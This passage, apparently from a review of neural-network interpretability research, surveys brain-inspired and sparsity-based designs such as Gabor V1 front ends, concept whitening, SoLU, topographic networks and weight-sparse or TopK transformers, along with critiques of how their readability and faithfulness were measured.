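Gabor filters don't always make a network more robust, even when their properties fall within the range measured in monkeys. This is some evidence against the idea that simple cells are a generally good way to represent images. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) compared two versions of the V1 front end. One drew the filters' properties from the measurements in monkeys, and the other drew them evenly from the same range. On corrupted images, the first was 7.85% more accurate than an ordinary network, in relative terms. The second was 8.72% less accurate than the first, which puts it slightly below the ordinary network.

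To find out why, Barbulescu and colleagues grouped the units by their properties and estimated each group's influence by multiplying the number of units by their average output and the average size of their outgoing weights. In the evenly sampled version, much of the influence came from units that combined very high spatial frequencies with very small receptive fields, which is almost absent from V1. So the benefit seems to come from the mix of filters in the population, and giving each unit a simple-cell shape isn't enough. The result may not be general, because it came from one network design on one dataset and other groups have reported gains from evenly spaced Gabor filters.

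Baidya and colleagues made eight versions of the V1 model by removing or changing parts of it. All eight did worse than the ordinary network on clean images, and none beat it on all four categories of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital effects). Simple-cell units helped with every category. Complex-cell units made the network more vulnerable to all four, although they had helped against adversarial attacks. Averaging the outputs of all eight versions improved accuracy on corrupted images by 38% without any loss on clean ones, but it requires running eight networks.

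These studies measured accuracy and robustness, not whether people could understand the networks. Mohammed (2025) did aim for interpretability, and says that adding the influence of V1's surrounds to a convolutional network improves both interpretability and robustness. There is little reason to expect fixed Gabor filters to make a network much easier to understand. They make the first layer readable, but ordinary training already produces mostly readable filters there, and nothing in the design restricts the later layers, where polysemantic units are a bigger problem. Fixed filters do let researchers know every unit's orientation, frequency and size exactly, which Barbulescu and colleagues relied on when they compared the groups' influence.

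### Assigning meanings to filters and axes

The earliest of the single-meaning designs also worked on images. In 2018 Quanshi Zhang and colleagues trained convolutional networks in which each filter in a late layer should detect one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head. A filter's output is a map of where in the image it responds. They compared each map with a set of templates, one for each position, with a peak at that position and low values elsewhere. A further blank template stood for images without the object. Training minimised the usual classification error plus, for each filter,

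−I(X; T)

where I is the mutual information between the filter's maps, X, and the templates, T. The penalty is lowest when each map clearly matches one template, so the filter has to respond in a single place or not at all.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the active regions overlapped with object parts that people had labelled, and whether they stayed at a constant distance from landmarks on the object. The new filters did better on both measures. The networks were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones at recognising a single category, but slightly more accurate at telling several apart. The method's main weakness is its assumption that a meaningful feature occurs once per image. This suits heads and feet, but a filter for fur or leaves should respond in many places at once, which the penalty would discourage.

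Concept whitening, which Zhi Chen, Yijie Bei and Cynthia Rudin introduced in 2020, lets people choose the meanings. It replaces one of a network's normalisation steps with

y = QᵀW(z − μ)

Here z is the layer's activity and μ is its average. W "whitens" the activity, making its axes uncorrelated and equal in variance. Q is a rotation. Someone supplies example images for each concept, such as "bed" or "aeroplane", and training adjusts Q so that each concept's examples produce as much activity as possible along that concept's axis. Meanwhile, the rest of the network learns its normal task. Chen and colleagues found that the axes separated their concepts well and that accuracy was about the same as in a standard network.

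The rotation makes features line up with units, so the method doesn't depend on whether they would line up on their own. However, it needs labelled examples of every concept, and the remaining axes stay unnamed. Whitening also requires the axes to be uncorrelated, even when the concepts they are meant to represent occur together. Beds and pillows often appear together, so an axis that tracked only beds would be correlated with one that tracked only pillows. At least one of the two axes must therefore represent something other than what its label suggests.

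### SoLU and the hidden features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make the units of language models readable without choosing their meanings. These models are transformers, and about half of the layers in a typical one consist of ordinary units with a nonlinear function. Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, replaced that function with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

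For a unit with activity x, softmax divides eˣ by the sum of eˣ over the whole layer. Large activities therefore suppress small ones, a little like inhibition between neighbouring cells. A feature that activates one unit strongly is preserved, while a feature spread across many units shrinks, which favours lining features up with units during training.

Used by itself, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding LayerNorm, a standard step that subtracts a layer's average activity and divides by its standard deviation. But LayerNorm can also undo what SoLU does. Take a layer of eight units and two inputs of the same overall length:

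| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in one unit, 0 in seven | 3.5 in one unit | 2.6 in one unit, −0.4 in seven |
| 2 in four units, 0 in four | 0.44 in each of four units | 1 in four units, −1 in four |

After SoLU, the largest activity for the concentrated input is eight times that for the spread-out input. LayerNorm reduces this ratio to less than three, and the spread-out pattern reaches the next layer at full strength. Elhage and colleagues examined the activities before LayerNorm, where the spread-out pattern is easy to miss.

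"Softmax Linear Units" reports a test of how easily people could interpret units in models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest of which had about 50 billion parameters. For each size, the researchers took 60 units from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one. Some of the researchers then looked at about 20 passages of text that strongly activated each unit, without knowing which model the unit came from. They had a minute or two to find one rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest responses. They succeeded for about 60% of SoLU units and 35% of ordinary ones in models of up to 40 layers. In the largest model, the figures were 42% and 33%. With LayerNorm added, SoLU models of every size performed about as well as ordinary ones, and training was less than 1% slower.

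This looked like a big gain with almost no drawback, and it did lead to discoveries. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress on the first such layer of ordinary models, but in SoLU models they quickly found units there that joined the pieces of a word together. A unit in a middle layer responded to numbers only when they were counts of people.

However, Elhage and colleagues suspected that other features had become harder to find. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand passages that activated a unit for the words "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, weak activity was much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal and not blinded, but the result is what we'd expect if weak activity carried features spread over many units. That would also explain why LayerNorm restored performance. The researchers took this as evidence for superposition, and warned that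 someone who looked only at the readable units could wrongly believe they had found all the features.

They later also became more pessimistic about their measure, because it covers only strong responses. SoLU concentrates strong activity in single units, so it tends to do well on a test of strong activity, regardless of what happens to weaker activity. A fair test of such designs has to include weak responses and the signal that the next layer receives. It also has to compare models that perform equally well, since a model can be made more readable at the expense of its performance.

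### Wiring costs and maps

Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark (2023) took a constraint from the brain that doesn't mention meanings at all. They gave each unit a position in space and penalised long connections, so that training minimised roughly

prediction error + λ Σ |w| × d

where w is a connection's weight, d is its length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight of 2 between units 3 apart costs 6. If the unit swaps places with one that is 1 away, the network computes exactly the same thing and the cost falls to 2. The method makes such swaps during training, because gradual changes to the weights rarely find them.

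The resulting networks were sparse, with related units near one another. When a network learned a formula with independent parts, for instance, the parts appeared as separate modules in a diagram of its connections. The tests mostly used small networks and simple problems, and the main evidence was that people could see the structure in the diagrams. This makes the gain hard to compare with SoLU's, which was at least measured in a blinded test.

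Topographic networks also give units positions, but encourage neighbours to respond alike. In the version that Eshed Margalit and colleagues published in 2024, the penalty for each layer is

1 − correlation(response similarity, 1/(1 + distance))

over pairs of units. It is smallest when the most similar units are the closest together. Their image network developed a map of orientations in an early layer, like the one Hubel and Wiesel inferred from their electrode paths, and patches of units selective for faces, bodies and scenes in a late one. In 2025 Mayukh Deb and colleagues applied a related penalty to standard image networks and to language models of up to 125 million parameters, with little loss of performance.

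A map makes it easier to find groups of similar units and intervene on them, as in the experiments that boosted or suppressed Topo-Omni's face units. But it doesn't give each unit a single meaning, because two neighbours that each respond to both cats and cars fully satisfy the penalty.

### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to build readable language models by training them on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each stage of the network.

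Sparse weights discourage superposition because they limit the number of connections, and a feature spread across several units takes more connections to read than a feature with its own unit. In the earlier example of six features stored in four units, a cat detector needed input from two units, but it would need only one connection if a single unit responded only to cats.

Gao and colleagues measured readability by the size of the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. For each task, a second program removed as much of the model as possible while keeping the error below a fixed level. It removed units by freezing their activity at its average value. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

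They then spent about a day studying each of three circuits by hand. The one for quotation marks has two steps:

1. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. At the end of the string, the model uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

The second unit is a scale rather than a detector, like the dual-feature cells in the visual cortex, because its sign carries the information.

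Gao and colleagues could test a prediction based on the circuit for nested lists. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0. After ten words or symbols, one bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two nested ones give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But after 40, two brackets give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a nested list for a flat one. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the explanation predicted an error nobody had been looking for.

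Gao and colleagues say that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights don't form such blocks. Most of the models had eight layers, and the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. Some units still had several meanings, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

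OpenAI's *Understanding Neural Networks through Sparse Circuits* says the results suggest "we can build larger models that are both capable and interpretable." The accompanying paper, however, says such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. It suggests building interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and looking for the same circuits in dense models. In a first attempt to connect the two kinds of model, the researchers trained a sparse model together with translators between its activity and a dense model's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still listed the amount of computing required and the limit of tens of millions of parameters as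 unsolved problems.

### Circuits that the full model may not use

A small circuit is only useful if the full model works the same way. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked readable. But Drori also tried a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The removal program found a circuit of about 30 elements that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to learn this rule. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about ten elements.

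Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun matches the first name. In the examples used to find the circuit, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using either the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the extracted circuits gave it a probability close to zero because they had used the opposite of the second name's gender.

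Individual units could also change their meaning between the full model and the extracted circuit. One unit responded to male names in the full model but to female names, with the opposite sign, in the circuit, so a label based on the circuit would have been wrong for the full model.

Drori removed units by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which may give more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues had also checked some of their explanations on the full model, as with the long lists. Drori faults the removal method, not the idea of training with sparse weights. Still, the original work measured readability mainly by circuit size, and Drori's results show that a search for small circuits can produce an appealing explanation of something the model doesn't do.

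In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing tasks. They removed one weight at a time, found where the model's predictions changed in a large body of text, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. Suppose removing a weight raises the error by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies brings the increase down to 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else should recover very little. To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75% of the effect in both directions, apply to no more than half of the text, and keep working on text that the language model hadn't seen.

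| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, same design and stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The comparison between the two story models is the most informative because they differ mainly in sparseness. It shows a clear benefit and doesn't depend on the method that Drori criticised. But about 85–90% of the remaining weights in the sparse models have no reliable short explanation, and such explanations describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

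### Letting only a few units respond

Other designs keep all their connections but limit how many units can be active. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a five-layer language model whose units compute

V_out × TopK(ReLU(V_in × x))

where V_in and V_out are tables of weights and TopK keeps the K largest activities and sets the rest to zero. Their main model has 8,192 units in each such layer and lets only eight respond at a time. This is close to building a sparse autoencoder into the model itself, so researchers don't have to wonder whether the elements they find belong to the network.

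The cut-off also closes SoLU's loophole within these layers, because a suppressed unit outputs exactly zero and no later rescaling can restore its value. The readability test had a language model describe each of 100 units from the text that activated it most, then use the description to predict which new passages activated the unit. Guessing would score 0.5. The new passages included some that activated the unit more weakly, which makes the test better than one based on strong responses alone.

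| Model | Units per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, equal performance | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

This is a large improvement, and the middle row shows that it comes more from sparseness than from the extra units. But the sparse model needs eight times as many units as a dense model to perform equally well, and it has to calculate all 8,192 activities to find the largest eight.

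Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and values of K, and found that cutting the number of active units from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times the width to maintain performance. They see this as a path to larger readable models, but all 35 were small and trained on stories for young children. When they compressed one of the sparse layers into a dense one, each dense unit took over parts of about 150 sparse units. Because the original features were known, this gave a rare direct view of superposition.

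Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, found a way to make the choice of units cheap. A separate gating network selects eight linear units from a very large pool, and it can do this without scoring every unit individually. The output is

Σ gᵢ × w_outᵢ × (w_inᵢ · z)

where z is the input and gᵢ is the strength that the gating network gives to unit i. Models of up to 4 billion parameters performed at least competitively with other designs given the same computing budget. Adding a ReLU to the units made them worse. So sparse activity doesn't have to cost performance, and may even improve it.

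However, Schug studied readability only in a four-layer model trained on children's stories, and looked at combinations of units instead of single ones. The combination active for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and the combinations for names resembled those for pronouns. For "wore", the most similar combinations had no obvious connection to the word. These results suggest that the population of units is organised, but they don't show that each unit has a meaning.

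The other recent method to reach billions of parameters changes the connections between words. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained existing models of up to 7 billion parameters with a penalty on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information from one word to another. They removed all but about 0.4% of the attention connections while keeping the original performance. This makes it much easier to trace which words influence which, but the method isn't designed to make single units clearer.

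The 50-billion-parameter SoLU model from 2022 is therefore still the largest of these models whose single units anyone has tested for readability. Most of SoLU's advantage had disappeared at that size, and Elhage and colleagues didn't know whether the units had become less clear or now represented ideas too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes.
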